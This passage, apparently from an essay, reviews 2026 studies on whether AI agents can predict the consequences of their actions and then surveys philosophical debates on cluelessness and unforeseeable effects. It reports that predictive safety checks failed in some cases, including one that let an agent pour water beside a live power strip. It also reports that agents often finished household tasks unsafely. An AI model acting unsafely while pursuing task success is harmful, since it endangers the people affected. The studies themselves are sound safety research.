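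Side effects are often irrelevant in this sense. If every task given to a coding agent ends when the repository's tests pass, its score will be the same whether it models the load on the database correctly, incorrectly or not at all. A goal such as keeping the whole site running for a year would make the load relevant, because a retry storm would count as a failure. But if the chance of an outage is only 1% or 2% a year, an agent could succeed for many years without ever considering that risk.

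## How well current AI agents predict the effects of their actions

Asking a model to predict the result of an action in a described situation, then comparing its answer with what happens, tests its world model more directly than watching an agent's choices does. Several 2026 studies did this with the kind of language models that run agents. The answers must be scored carefully, because a model can often be nearly right by predicting that nothing will change.

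### Why copying the present scores so well

*SCRATCHWORLD* (Lin, 2026) tested models on small games and animations from Scratch, a programming environment where users build programs by stacking blocks. When a Scratch project's random numbers are fixed, the same inputs always produce the same results, including the values of variables that never appear on screen, so every question has one correct answer.

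In Lin's main example, the player moves a basket to catch apples. The basket is at x = 208 and the score is 7 when the player presses the right arrow. The key press would move the basket 40 steps, but the edge of the stage stops it at 240. There it touches an apple, so the program deletes the apple, raises the score to 8 and sends a message that makes a penguin change costume. In total, six of the 496 fields that describe the game change.

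Copying the present state gets 490 of the 496 fields right, or 98.8%, without predicting anything. A model that has learned only that the arrow adds 40 wrongly predicts x = 248 and also scores 98.8%.

Lin's main measure counts only changes. To get credit, a model has to name a field that changed and give its new value. If k fields really change, and the model names m fields and gets c of them right, its score is

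F1 = 2c/(k + m)

The copier names no fields and scores 0. The model that answered 248 also scores 0, but it would score 2/(6 + 1), or 29%, if naming the right field were enough.

In Lin's longer tests, where models predict the final state after a series of actions, copying the starting state gets 91.4% of the fields right. In the single-action tests, copying gets no credit for predicting changes. The two figures come from different items, so they don't show how copying would score on both measures for the same item, but they do show why the usual measure, the share of fields predicted correctly, is a poor guide for agents. A forecast that nothing will change gives every possible action the same result, so it can't help an agent choose between them.

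### Results with the rules hidden and shown

Lin tested seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the main test, the models saw the current state and the action but not the program. Some projects were synthetic, built to isolate one mechanism such as a collision or a delayed effect, and others were real ones made by Scratch users.

| | Synthetic, rules hidden | Real, rules hidden | Synthetic, rules shown |
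| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of seven models | 30.0% | 0% | 55.4% |
| Worst of seven models | 0% | 0% | 41.9% |
| Simple rule of thumb | 10.3% | 0% | – |
| Running the program | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The zeros for real projects are weaker evidence of poor prediction than they seem. A model that sees one state and one key press may have no way to work out what an unfamiliar program will do, and Lin gives no human scores for comparison. The last column is stronger evidence because the answer follows from what is in the prompt, yet the best model got only slightly more than half the available credit. Demski and Garrabrant's logical uncertainty is a practical problem here, since working out the consequences of the rules is much harder than reading them.

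Most errors were about which fields would change. With the rules hidden, six of the seven models gave the right value whenever they named the right field, but they lost credit for leaving out fields that changed and adding fields that didn't. An agent that made the same kind of mistake with the retry edit would leave the database's load off its list of effects, and better arithmetic wouldn't fix that omission.

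The synthetic scores are based on 17 items. Lin's precision and recall figures are consistent with 33 changed fields in total, of which Opus 5 got nine right and GPT-5.6 Sol three, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. Giving the models file and command-line tools raised Opus 5's score from 30.0% to 36.9%, or three more correct fields, and lowered Sol's from 14.0% to 10.5%, or one fewer. More reasoning time didn't reliably help either. But the gap between 55.4% and the 100% from running the program is too large to be explained by the small sample.

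In another test, models had to predict whether an event would occur and name the chain of rules that would cause it. The event occurred in half of the 120 cases. In 840 answers, the seven models predicted it only 12 times, ten of them correctly. No model gave an exactly correct chain. Because Lin gave no credit for partly correct chains and the models seldom predicted an event, the test shows more clearly that they overlook events than how far they can trace a chain.

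Lin also tested whether models could predict what would happen if one thing were different, such as a sprite's position. Kimi K3 had the highest score on cases where the outcome changed, 40.4%, but recognised only 37.0% of the cases where it stayed the same. DeepSeek-V4-Flash recognised all the unchanged cases but scored 19.7% on the changed ones. An agent needs both abilities, because a model that predicts harm from every action can't help it choose between them.

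Predictions got worse over longer runs, especially for hidden variables. As runs lengthened from two actions to twenty, average accuracy fell by 6.9 percentage points for the whole state and by 14.2 points for its hidden part. In a company's systems, the hidden part might include the backlog in a queue, which determines whether a retry storm can start.

### Newer models, and worlds with other people in them

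Lin's tests did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. *GlobeBench* (2026) tested both, along with other models, as simulators that must work out how an environment responds to each action. Astra did well on long tests that depend on hidden state, but it failed 20 of 76 tests of one kind. In one wrong answer, a model correctly applied formulas given 720 turns earlier but had lost track of the value they required. After reading 22 items, the researchers concluded that models differ mostly in how well they track hidden state, and less in how well they apply rules. This fits Lin's finding that predictions of hidden variables deteriorate fastest.

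Other people's decisions add a difficulty that neither study covers. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, used records of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and then carry them out simultaneously. Models had to predict the whole board after the next round:

| | All orders known | Own orders only |
| --- | --- | --- |
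| GPT-6 Sol | 40.5% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on game records | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| Assume that every known order succeeds | 51.1% | 7.7% |
| Assume that nothing changes | 1.7% | 1.7% |

The second column is closer to an agent's real situation. There, GPT-6 Sol predicts no better than a baseline which assumes that GPT-6 Sol's own orders succeed and no other player moves. This is harder to see when the board is scored unit by unit, because predicting no change scores 81.5% on that measure, compared with 83.3% for GPT-6 Sol.

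No model could get every board right from one player's orders, because the other orders are secret. The small trained model's results show that some improvement is possible, but most of its gains came in quiet rounds, and it got only 1.8% of boards right when units were moving. Asking GPT-6 Sol to also predict the other players' behaviour raised its overall score from 7.5% to 11.9%.

Ni and colleagues then changed one player's orders and used the game's rules to find out what difference this made. For the kinds of changes tested, GPT-6 Sol often predicted effects that did not occur. When the new orders made no difference, it still predicted a different board 40% of the time if it knew only that player's orders, and 83% of the time if it knew everyone's.

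Such errors can also mislead an agent that uses the model to plan. In one experiment, an agent generated up to ten candidate sets of orders and used a small trained model to pick the best. When the model was given the other players' orders, its picks were nearly as good as those made with the game's actual rules. When it wasn't given those orders, the agent gained almost nothing, although the model predicted larger gains as the number of candidates grew. The option with the highest forecast is often the one the model overestimates most, and adding candidates creates more chances for overestimation. The opponents were copies of a fixed program, so the results might differ against humans.

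### When a causal graph helps

One proposed remedy is to build causal structure into the model. In the synthetic systems described earlier, Madapathi compared a planner that learned a causal graph with planners that used three other kinds of model. The table shows each planner's excess safety violations, on a scale where a planner with the true equations scores 0 and one that assumes its actions change nothing scores 1.

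| | With a causal graph | Best model without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 variables, action sets one | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 10 variables, action sets two | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 20 variables, action sets one | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| 20 variables, action sets two | 0.40 | 0.54 |

During training, no planner had seen an action that set two variables at once. A graph helps with new combinations because the model learns separately how each variable responds to its causes and can then combine those responses. For single-variable actions in the smaller systems, the graph-based planner was safer in only 8 of 15 paired runs, so the difference could easily be chance.

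These gains amount to 20% to 37% fewer excess violations, far less than the 36-fold improvement that Madapathi has withdrawn. The earlier test had an empty graph and no causal chain to trace, and its dangerous actions also used values outside the range in the training data. Moving those values inside that range cut the rival Transformer's violation rate from 15.6% to 2.0%, so most of its apparent failure to understand actions came from its inability to extrapolate.

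The graph helped only when its nodes were the variables that the actions set. When the model had to construct its own internal variables, it did worse than all the other methods, with excess violations of 0.68 in the smaller systems and 0.90 in the larger ones. Setting the model's third variable didn't correspond to setting the third real one, so the planner simulated the wrong action.

The experiment also favoured the graph, because the systems had exactly the form the model assumed and every variable was visible, though noisy. For a coding agent, somebody would have to choose the variables from a much larger system. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) notes a similar problem with language models, which may have to predict from a prompt that can't hold the full state and omits relevant evidence.

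### Having a forecast and using it

Even a perfect forecast helps only if the agent requests it and uses it sensibly. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on simple tasks such as crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole. Before acting in the real environment, a model could try any action in an exact copy of it, so the simulated results contained no errors.

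GPT-5 used the copy in 21% of tasks, Llama 4 Maverick in almost all of them, and the smallest Qwen model in 7%. Access to the copy lowered average success for six of the nine models, left one unchanged and raised the other two by one or two percentage points. It helped more in some cases, such as crossing the lake, where GPT-5's success rose from 77% to 89%. When the researchers required simulation, average success fell on all four types of task.

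Models that ran more simulations succeeded less often, but harder tasks may have prompted more simulation, so this alone doesn't show that simulating did harm. The records of what the models did are more informative. They show that some models kept replanning without making progress, and some used the simulator to confirm a single idea when they should have compared several.

These models are now more than a year old, and Qian and colleagues tested no Claude or Gemini models. But newer agents also seem to skip optional forecasts most of the time. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents could request a forecast of the risks of a planned action. GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 25% of digital office tasks and in none of the simulated household tasks.

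The study also tested a compulsory check, which forecast the risks of each proposed action and blocked those it judged too dangerous. By default, the same language model proposed the actions and made the forecasts. Each cell compares no forecast with the compulsory check:

| Agent's model | Safety score, digital | Completion score, digital | Household tasks completed and confirmed safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
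| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The check made all four agents safer in digital tasks, but they usually completed less work. In household tasks it helped only Gemini. With the check, the models had to process 6.3 times as much text in digital tasks (about 850,000 tokens per task, up from 135,000) and about 3.2 times as much in household tasks.

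Zhao and colleagues had seven models predict, from recorded runs, whether the current action or a later one would break a safety rule. The models looked up to six actions ahead in digital tasks and three in household tasks. For several models, recall (the share of real violations that a model flags) fell sharply after the first step, while overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. A model can miss most violations and still be accurate if violations are rare. For example, if 5 of every 100 actions break a rule, a model that never gives a warning is 95% accurate but has a recall of zero.

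The drop in recall overstates the difficulty of tracing consequences, because predicting a violation three actions ahead also requires guessing which actions the agent will take in between. The drop also wasn't universal, and recall held up comparatively well for the model from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which was trained to predict how environments respond to actions. The paper reports that this training also improved the model's results on agent tasks, and that the model now predicted responses in its reasoning before acting. But the paper checked those predictions only for the environment's next response, so it doesn't show that the model can predict further ahead.

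Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents used the content of forecasts by replacing the explanations with irrelevant text. Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. The real forecast still determined whether an action was blocked, so Qwen's result shows only that it could stay safe without the explanations. Gemini's safety and completion scores both fell, which suggests that it used them. When the researchers reversed the forecasts, the check tended to block safe actions. Qwen then scored only 13.7 for completion but 90.1 for safety, because an agent that does very little breaks few rules.

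One household run shows how a correct warning can fail to prevent harm. An agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The check blocked the action and advised switching off the strip, but the simulated strip had no switch. When the agent proposed pouring again, the forecast mentioned the hazard but described it as manageable. It put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, so the check let the agent pour beside the live strip.

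Trying each action in a separate copy of the system, instead of predicting its result, raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 but made little difference for Qwen and GLM. Trying a single action can't reveal a violation that a later action will cause, or an effect that takes a month to appear.

### How agents finish long tasks without deep prediction

These results seem hard to reconcile with what agents can now do. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) finds that, with good supporting software, examples in the prompt and enough room to act, the model comes close to the maximum score on many isolated benchmarks for embodied agents such as robots, though long-horizon reasoning and recovery from failure remain problems. In the digital tasks above, agents without a forecaster scored 84 to 90 out of 100 for completion.

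The main explanation is that agents get feedback. As with the deep goals in the theorems on world models, they can check each step and correct it, for example by running the tests after an edit and trying again if any fail. Ni and colleagues measured how much feedback helps prediction. Five rounds into a Diplomacy game, given only one player's orders, GPT-6 Sol's unit-by-unit score was 53.9% when it had to build on its own earlier predictions and 86.6% when it saw the true board before each round.

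Suppose a task has 100 steps, and the agent correctly predicts the effect of each step 80% of the time. If the agent had to plan everything in advance, the chance that all 100 predictions were right would be 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about two in ten billion. Now suppose a test shows after each attempt whether the step worked, and the agent can try each step up to five times. The chance that all five attempts at a step fail is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, so the agent finishes the whole task 97% of the time. This assumes that the test catches every failure, that failed attempts do no lasting damage, and that each new attempt is as likely to work as the first.

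Being able to complete longer tasks is therefore different from being able to trace consequences further. In the example, allowing more attempts per step would let the agent finish much longer tasks without improving its predictions. Some long tasks do need foresight, for instance when an early design choice is hard to undo, and an agent that does well at those must be predicting some of the effects of its actions. But a success rate alone doesn't show whether an agent foresaw problems or fixed them after they occurred.

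Feedback doesn't help with effects that appear after the task ends. Suppose each attempt in the example also has a 1% chance of causing a problem that nobody will notice until next month. The agent makes about 125 attempts, so the chance of at least one such problem is about 71%, compared with 63% if it made only one attempt per step. Retrying improves the result the agent can see, but it also raises the chance of delayed problems, which usually appear after the agent has stopped running.

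The household tasks show that an agent can complete nearly every task yet often do so unsafely when it gets feedback on success but not on safety. Without a forecaster, GLM-5.3-Flash completed 98.7% of its tasks. The published percentages imply that 43 of 152 runs were both successful and confirmed safe, and that the safety checks were inconclusive for another 26. Even if all 26 were safe, the agent succeeded safely at most 45% of the time. Not every violation was a failure of prediction, since an agent can foresee a hazard and carry on anyway.

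Good tests can reveal some distant effects early. If the company's test suite included a simulated database failure, the coding agent would see the 64 attempts within seconds and could change its edit. But someone has to think of that test first, and an agent that didn't foresee the effect may not write it.

An agent can also know that an action is dangerous without tracing its consequences. In one of Zhao and colleagues' runs, an agent with no forecaster switched off an electric fan before cleaning it, which is common safety advice. Engineers' guides also warn against stacking retries, so an agent that has learned from them might avoid the edit without simulating anything. Tests in unfamiliar games leave out this kind of knowledge and may underestimate agents in ordinary situations. However, guides don't cover the details of a particular company's system, such as how its server orders its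 queue.

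## May effects that cannot be foreseen be ignored?

A coding agent that stops running when the tests pass won't see an outage that its edit causes a month later, and it probably won't predict the outage either. One could argue that the agent may ignore such effects because good and bad surprises cancel out on average, because an agent can be guided only by what it can know, or because worrying about remote effects would stop it from ever acting. Philosophers have debated these claims at length since 2000, when Lenman published his case against consequentialism.

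If Lenman is right and Shiller is wrong, ordinary acts have huge long-run effects that nobody can foresee. The effects a person can foresee would then be, in Lenman's phrase, a drop in the ocean, and consequentialists would have no idea which act is right. Lenman concluded that consequentialism fails. Greaves points out that other moral theories face the same problem, because any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight.

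Dorsey (2012) replies in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness* that the argument should worry consequentialists no more than scepticism about knowledge should worry people who believe in a real world outside their minds. This may protect consequentialism, but an agent choosing between two edits still needs to know what to do about effects it can't foresee.

### Cancelling in fact and cancelling on average

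In 2006, Tyler Cowen replied to Lenman that the unforeseen good and bad effects of different acts will balance out. According to Greaves, Cowen considers this an adequate reply at least for "big" actions. Her square-root calculation shows that independent effects don't balance out, but a large enough foreseen benefit can still outweigh them. Suppose an act's unforeseen effects add up to a normally distributed total with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1,000 units. If the foreseen benefit is 2,000, the act has a 97.7% chance of turning out better than the alternative. If the foreseen benefit is 1, the chance is 50.04%. If effects keep accumulating until there are a hundred times as many, the standard deviation rises to 10,000, and even the act with a foreseen benefit of 2,000 has only a 58% chance of turning out better.

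Greaves's reply, which also covers small acts, is that an agent that doesn't know the future has to compare expected values. An act with a foreseen benefit of 1 is better by exactly 1 in expectation if the unforeseen effects average zero, however large their standard deviation. She argues that they do average zero, because for every story in which helping an old lady across the road leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does.

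This relies on a principle of indifference, which says to give equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman and many other philosophers reject the principle because it can give contradictory answers. Suppose you know only that someone is about to take a book from a shelf and that each book has a cover of one colour. The chance of red is ½ if you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but 1/n if you divide them into n colours.

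Greaves concedes that nobody knows how to state the principle so that it avoids such trouble everywhere. She still thinks rejecting all reasoning of this kind would go too far, because medical statistics depends on it. Researchers normally interpret a trial by starting from probabilities that favour no particular result. Mason, in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), accepts that nobody can defend the principle independently but argues that giving it up would mean giving up practical rationality altogether. She compares it to induction, which the philosopher P. F. Strawson saw as part of being rational and needing no further support.

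For large effects, the odds have to be almost perfectly even. If an act's unforeseen effects will total either +1,000 or −1,000, each with a probability of 50%, their expected value is 0. If the odds are 50.1 to 49.9 in favour of the good outcome, it is

0.501 × 1,000 − 0.499 × 1,000 = 2

That is enough to outweigh a foreseen loss of 1, and any probability above 50.05% would be enough. Ordinary experience would not reveal such a small bias, because distinguishing 50.1% from 50% takes about two million cases by the standard used earlier for rollouts.

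So an agent can't establish even odds by observation or from a lack of data. It needs a symmetry like the one in Greaves's paired stories. Some effects of the retry edit have this symmetry. The edit shifts page load times by milliseconds, so some user may leave home a moment later and eventually have a different child. Every such story has an equally plausible counterpart in which the agent leaves the default alone. But the story in which one click causes 64 attempts at a failing database has no such counterpart, because without the edit one click causes one attempt.

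Lenman also objected that an expected value of zero means something different when it reflects ignorance of huge effects than when it reflects knowledge that there are none. He is right about the difference, but it mainly affects how much effort the agent should put into finding out more. If the act has a foreseen benefit of 1 and unforeseen effects of plus or minus 1,000 at even odds, learning the sign in advance is worth almost 500. If the agent already knows that there are no further effects, finding out more is worth nothing. If it has no way to find out more, it should make the same choice in both cases.

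### Reasons on both sides

Greaves calls the old lady's case simple cluelessness, because nothing suggests that the unforeseen effects of helping are better or worse than those of not helping. She contrasts it with complex cluelessness, where there are reasons to expect one act to have systematically better remote effects, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them.

Her main example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Charity evaluators count the children's lives it saves. But saving children also affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Outside funding for health services may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide their own. These effects could outweigh the lives saved. Indifference doesn't help, because the arguments on the two sides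 concern different mechanisms and so aren't symmetrical, and an unsettled dispute doesn't make each side 50% likely to be right.

The retry edit could raise such a question too. Retries spare users brief failures, but they may also hide a failing disk from the engineers, who then replace it too late. Yet without retries, an early outage might have led the company to redesign the whole system, perhaps badly. An agent could list such considerations for a long time without finding a way to compare them.

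In *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, Friederich (2025) suggests a way to tell the two kinds of cluelessness apart in most cases. A cause is sensitive if small changes in the background would have stopped it from producing its effect, and insensitive if it would have produced the effect anyway. Helping the old lady leads to one particular child's birth only because countless other details happen to be right, and when effects are this sensitive, the agent's cluelessness is usually simple. Smoking is an insensitive cause of cancer, since it causes cancer in people with very different lives. When an agent has reason to suspect that its action has unforeseen effects of this second kind, its cluelessness is usually complex.

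By this test, the extra attempts at the database deserve attention, since they would follow a database failure on almost any day and from almost any cause. Friederich gives an exception to the pattern, in which someone hurrying to catch a boat reaches a fork with no signpost. The choice of road robustly determines whether they catch the boat, but they have no reason to prefer either road, so their cluelessness is simple.

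Friederich also finds Greaves's original definition of simple cluelessness too strict, because it requires every unforeseen effect to be equally likely either way. Helping the old lady, for example, makes it more likely that you will later befriend her or fall in love with her son. He requires only that there be no reason to expect the unforeseen effects of one act to be substantially better overall than those of the other.

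*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a discussion note, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. At the least, where the line between them falls depends on how much an agent has considered. An agent that has never thought about the database may see no reason to expect its action to do good rather than harm, but asking what happens when the database is slow would end that apparent symmetry.

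### What an agent can know

Even if an agent can be guided only by what it can know, it doesn't have to know that an effect will happen to take it into account. Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable, for the purpose of comparing expected values, if the choice changes its probability in a definite direction, even when the effect is very unlikely either way. An agent that can't predict an outage in March can still know that stacked retries make outages more likely.

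An agent can also learn what its model does not already contain by reading more code, asking an engineer or consulting the published guides. It could have discovered the load on the database this way, but it makes little sense to blame an agent for missing an effect that no practical inquiry would have revealed.

An effect may matter even if nobody can predict it. Suppose an agent must press one of two unlabelled buttons and knows that one of them deletes the company's only backup. It has no reason to prefer either button, but the deletion would still be serious, so the agent has a strong reason to try to find out which button is which before pressing one.

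### When nobody has seen the effect

People also dismiss effects because none have turned up so far. Whether this is good evidence depends on how likely someone would have been to see the effect if it were real. Call that chance s. If there are no false alarms, Bayes' rule gives

odds that the effect is real, after seeing nothing = odds before × (1 − s)

When s is close to 1, seeing nothing nearly rules the effect out. When s is close to 0, it changes almost nothing.

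Suppose the agent starts out thinking it 50% likely that its edit will cause a retry storm once every two years on average, and 50% likely that it will never cause one:

| What happens without a retry storm | Chance of seeing nothing if the effect is real | Probability that the effect is real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One month of normal use | 96% | 49% |
| One year | 61% | 38% |
| Two years | 37% | 27% |
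| Ten years | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| A simulated database failure that would expose the problem 95% of the time | 5% | 5% |

The simulated failure might take a few minutes and provides as much evidence as six years of waiting. An agent that stops running when its task ends has an s of zero for everything that happens later, so the fact that it has never seen its edits cause harm a month later is no evidence that they are harmless.

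Somebody also has to trace the harm to its cause. If engineers trace only half of all retry storms to the edits that caused them, two years without a storm traced to the edit count as at most one year in the table.

A small probability can still leave an expected effect that isn't negligible. In the earlier example, a long outage lost 250,000 requests, so one every two years loses an average of 125,000 requests a year. The 5% probability that remains after the simulated failure reveals no problem means an expected loss of about 6,000 requests a year. Compared with having no retries, the edit saves about 365,000 requests a year, so the agent could ignore the remaining risk, and should make the edit even if the storms were certain. But if the agent could instead retry at a single layer, that would save almost as many requests, so the expected loss of 6,000 is enough to decide against the edit.

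### Probabilities without exact values

All of these calculations start from a probability, and the 50% in the table was invented. In complex cases, the evidence may not support any exact number. Many philosophers would therefore represent the agent's beliefs by a set of probabilities, all compatible with its evidence, and call one option better only if it is better under every probability in the set.

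When the stakes are high, even a slightly imprecise probability can prevent an agent from judging an act. If the chance that the unforeseen effects total +1,000 rather than −1,000 lies anywhere between 49.9% and 50.1%, their expected value lies between −2 and 2. An act with a foreseen benefit of 1 then has an expected value between −1 and 3, so the agent can't say whether it is better than doing nothing.

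Andreas Mogensen applied this idea in 2021 to a choice between giving to the malaria charity and giving to a charity that grants wishes to seriously ill children. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, put invented numbers on his example:

| | Child at risk of malaria | Sick child | Future people if resources run out | Future people otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
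| Malaria charity | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Wish charity | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

The chance that resources run out is 30% after a gift to the wish charity and between 30% and 80% after a gift to the malaria charity. This gives the wish charity an expected value of 6 and the malaria charity an expected value between −60 and 15. Neither charity is better at every probability in that range, although the malaria charity does ten times as much good for the people the donor can identify.

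Greaves considers three rules for such cases. A liberal rule permits any option unless another is better on every probability in the set, so it permits both gifts. A restrictive rule permits an option only if no other is better on any of the probabilities, so it forbids both. On the third rule, it is indeterminate whether either gift is permissible. Greaves finds this rule the most promising because it explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable. Choosing between two options known to be equally good isn't uncomfortable, since picking one at random is fine. But the third rule is no more help than the others to an agent that has to choose.

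She also takes seriously the view that a rational agent should settle on exact probabilities and act on them. She observes that decisions about jobs, having children or giving up caffeine have the same structure, yet most people make them without feeling paralysed. So either people worry too much about charity, or complex cluelessness doesn't fully explain why they worry.

Imprecise probabilities also don't prevent every comparison. Suppose the agent can estimate only that the retry edit adds between zero and three percentage points to the yearly chance of a long outage. The expected loss is then between 0 and 7,500 requests a year. Even the upper figure is far below the 365,000 requests that the edit rescues compared with having no retries, so the agent isn't clueless about that comparison.

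### Possibilities nobody has thought of

An agent can assign a range of probabilities only to possibilities it has thought of. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that people who want to do the most good for everyone, including in the far future, can't conceive of many of the relevant futures. He thinks intuition doesn't solve the problem, because nobody's overall impression of a strategy accounts for the missing factors precisely enough. He proposes an expected value that explicitly includes what one is unaware of, and concludes that it can't be used to rank strategies for improving the world as a whole.

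An agent can account for effects it cannot foresee by adding a catch-all possibility, "something I haven't thought of". Kollin and colleagues cite philosophers of science who see no principled way to decide how probable such a catch-all is, and others who suggest giving it no probability at all. They prefer a middle course of giving it a wide range of probabilities. The agent also has to judge how good or bad the catch-all would be, which is hard without knowing what the catch-all contains.

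People have some evidence about the kinds of effects they overlook, so they can have a reason to think that an effect they have never thought of is good or bad. If past plans to improve the world often turned out to have a neglected drawback, the next plan probably has one too. That evidence is hard to weigh against the plan's visible merits, which makes the cluelessness complex rather than simple.

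The Effective Altruism Forum's competition for critiques of the argument drew 76 essays in August 2026. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that Elliott Thornley won first prize. The judges, who included DiGiovanni and Mogensen, chose not to award an additional prize of up to $50,000.

A coding agent can estimate the risk of unforeseen effects better than someone planning for the next thousand years, because it can look up how often similar changes have gone wrong in unexpected ways. In the earlier example, that was two in 400. The unforeseen effects of its edits are also probably harmful more often than helpful. The agent chose the edit for the benefits it could see, so whatever it missed is more likely to be harmful, and a working system has more ways to break than to improve. This is an inference and may not hold everywhere. Where it does, an agent that assumes its unforeseen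 effects balance out will be too willing to act.

### Would remote effects prevent all action?

An agent that tried to trace every effect would never finish. A stopping rule solves that problem, but the agent still needs some estimate of the effects it hasn't traced, and that estimate needn't be zero.

A moral version of the worry is harder to answer. In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) direct it at non-consequentialists, most of whom hold that the reasons against causing harm are stronger than the reasons to provide equally large benefits. In their example, you get a dollar if you shake a sealed box with a pair of enchanted dice inside. A roll below the average will save someone's life, and any other roll will kill someone. On the usual non-consequentialist view, you shouldn't shake the box, because the chance of saving a life doesn't make up for the chance of killing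 someone.

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that driving to the supermarket is much the same. The trip changes who is born, some of those people will cause fatal crashes, and other fatal crashes will no longer happen. In the example with effects of plus or minus 1,000 at even odds, counting harm double changes the expected value from 0 to

0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 2,000 = −500

No shopping trip is worth causing deaths in crashes. Staying at home also allows some people to die in crashes, but on the usual view allowing harm is less bad than causing it. So the best course is to do as little as possible.

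Giving more weight to benefits one causes than to benefits one merely allows would restore the balance. MacAskill and Mogensen reject this with another example, in which you can use the only vial of a drug to save one person or let someone else use it to save five. You should obviously let the five be saved, and it would be strange to give saving the one extra weight because you would do it yourself.

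They also consider six objections and find none very plausible. One is that you don't cause harm if the chain of effects runs through other people's voluntary acts. This objection would be little help with the retry edit, because its chain runs mostly through software. Another is that unforeseeable consequences are morally irrelevant. Lenman recommends this position to non-consequentialists, and it blocks the argument completely, but it also seems to imply that a person needn't care whether the dice box sits at the start of a long chain or a short one.

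The solution they find most promising is to accept a very demanding duty to do good, aimed at the long-term future. Friederich doubts that this aim avoids cluelessness, because serious attempts to shape the distant future are hard to predict and tend to backfire. Kollin and colleagues give examples from his paper, such as cuts in nuclear weapons that weaken deterrence and research against pandemics that helps someone make a bioweapon.

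Counting harms more heavily than benefits is a real problem when effects are enormous and equally likely to be good or bad. But the argument doesn't show that considering remote effects must prevent action. If harms and benefits count equally, symmetrical effects cancel out. Even an agent that counts harms double can choose the retry edit over no retries, since 365,000 rescued requests outweigh twice the 125,000 lost to a storm every two years.

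### Setting aside what one is clueless about

Many people feel that the donor in Mogensen's example should give to the malaria charity and ignore the effects that nobody can assess. Kollin and colleagues turn this feeling into a theory called bracketing. It is a different rule for choosing, not a shortcut for estimating total expected value, and it has two versions.

Bottom-up bracketing considers each affected person separately. It sets aside everyone for whom it is unclear which option is better, then adds up the effects on the rest. In the donation example, it sets aside future people and compares 10 with 1, so it favors the malaria charity.

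This version can go badly wrong. Suppose option A gives Ann 1 unit and gives 10 units to either Bob or Carol. Option B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 units to whichever of Bob and Carol would have missed out under A. Nobody has any idea which of them that is. Either way, B produces 20 units in total and A produces 11. But it is unclear which option is better for Bob, or which is better for Carol, so bottom-up bracketing ignores them both and picks A because it gives Ann 1 unit.

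Top-down bracketing avoids this by looking for the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear. Here the comparison is clear for all three people taken together, so B wins. In the donation example, the largest such group is the two children, so the malaria charity wins again. Kollin and colleagues favour this version, while *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous entry in the forum's competition, defends the other. When there are several largest groups and their comparisons favour different options, top-down bracketing gives no verdict.

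Both versions can also rank options in a cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, because each comparison sets aside different people. An agent with such preferences might accept a needless loss. Suppose it holds A and will later have the chance to swap it for B or C. It may foresee that it would end up with B, and so accept a slightly worse version of A now, although it could have kept A itself. Kollin and colleagues prevent this by first ruling out any plan that involves choosing an option with clearly worse total consequences, and then bracketing only among the plans that remain.

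The philosopher Brian Hedden objects to the reasoning behind a related principle. He argues that if it is unclear which option is better for Bob, the reasons on Bob's side aren't exactly balanced, so a small reason on Ann's side needn't decide the matter. Kollin and colleagues reply that the objection assumes its own conclusion, since on their view an unclear comparison provides no reason either way. Their reply defends the theory's consistency, but the positive case for the theory still rests largely on the intuition about examples like the two charities.

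A more practical difficulty is that the verdict depends on how the agent divides up the effects. Suppose the retry edit will certainly help every user this week, but its effect on them next year is unclear and could be much larger. If the agent divides the effects by week, it brackets out next year and makes the edit. If it divides them by user, the overall effect on each user is unclear, so it brackets out every user and has no basis for a decision. Kollin and colleagues suggest dividing the effects by short episodes in people's lives, or by regions of space and time, partly because different acts lead to different people being born. But it is hard to see why a region of space and time should matter morally in its own right.

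Bracketing applies only to effects that an agent has considered and still can't compare, so it doesn't permit the agent to ignore whatever its model leaves out. An agent that considered the database would find stacked retries clearly riskier than retries at a single layer, so it would have nothing to bracket. Kollin and colleagues admit that their version of bracketing for sequences of decisions may not always recommend gathering information when it intuitively should. This is a serious gap for a coding agent, because opening one more file often makes an unclear effect clear.

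## When small acts are repeated by many copies

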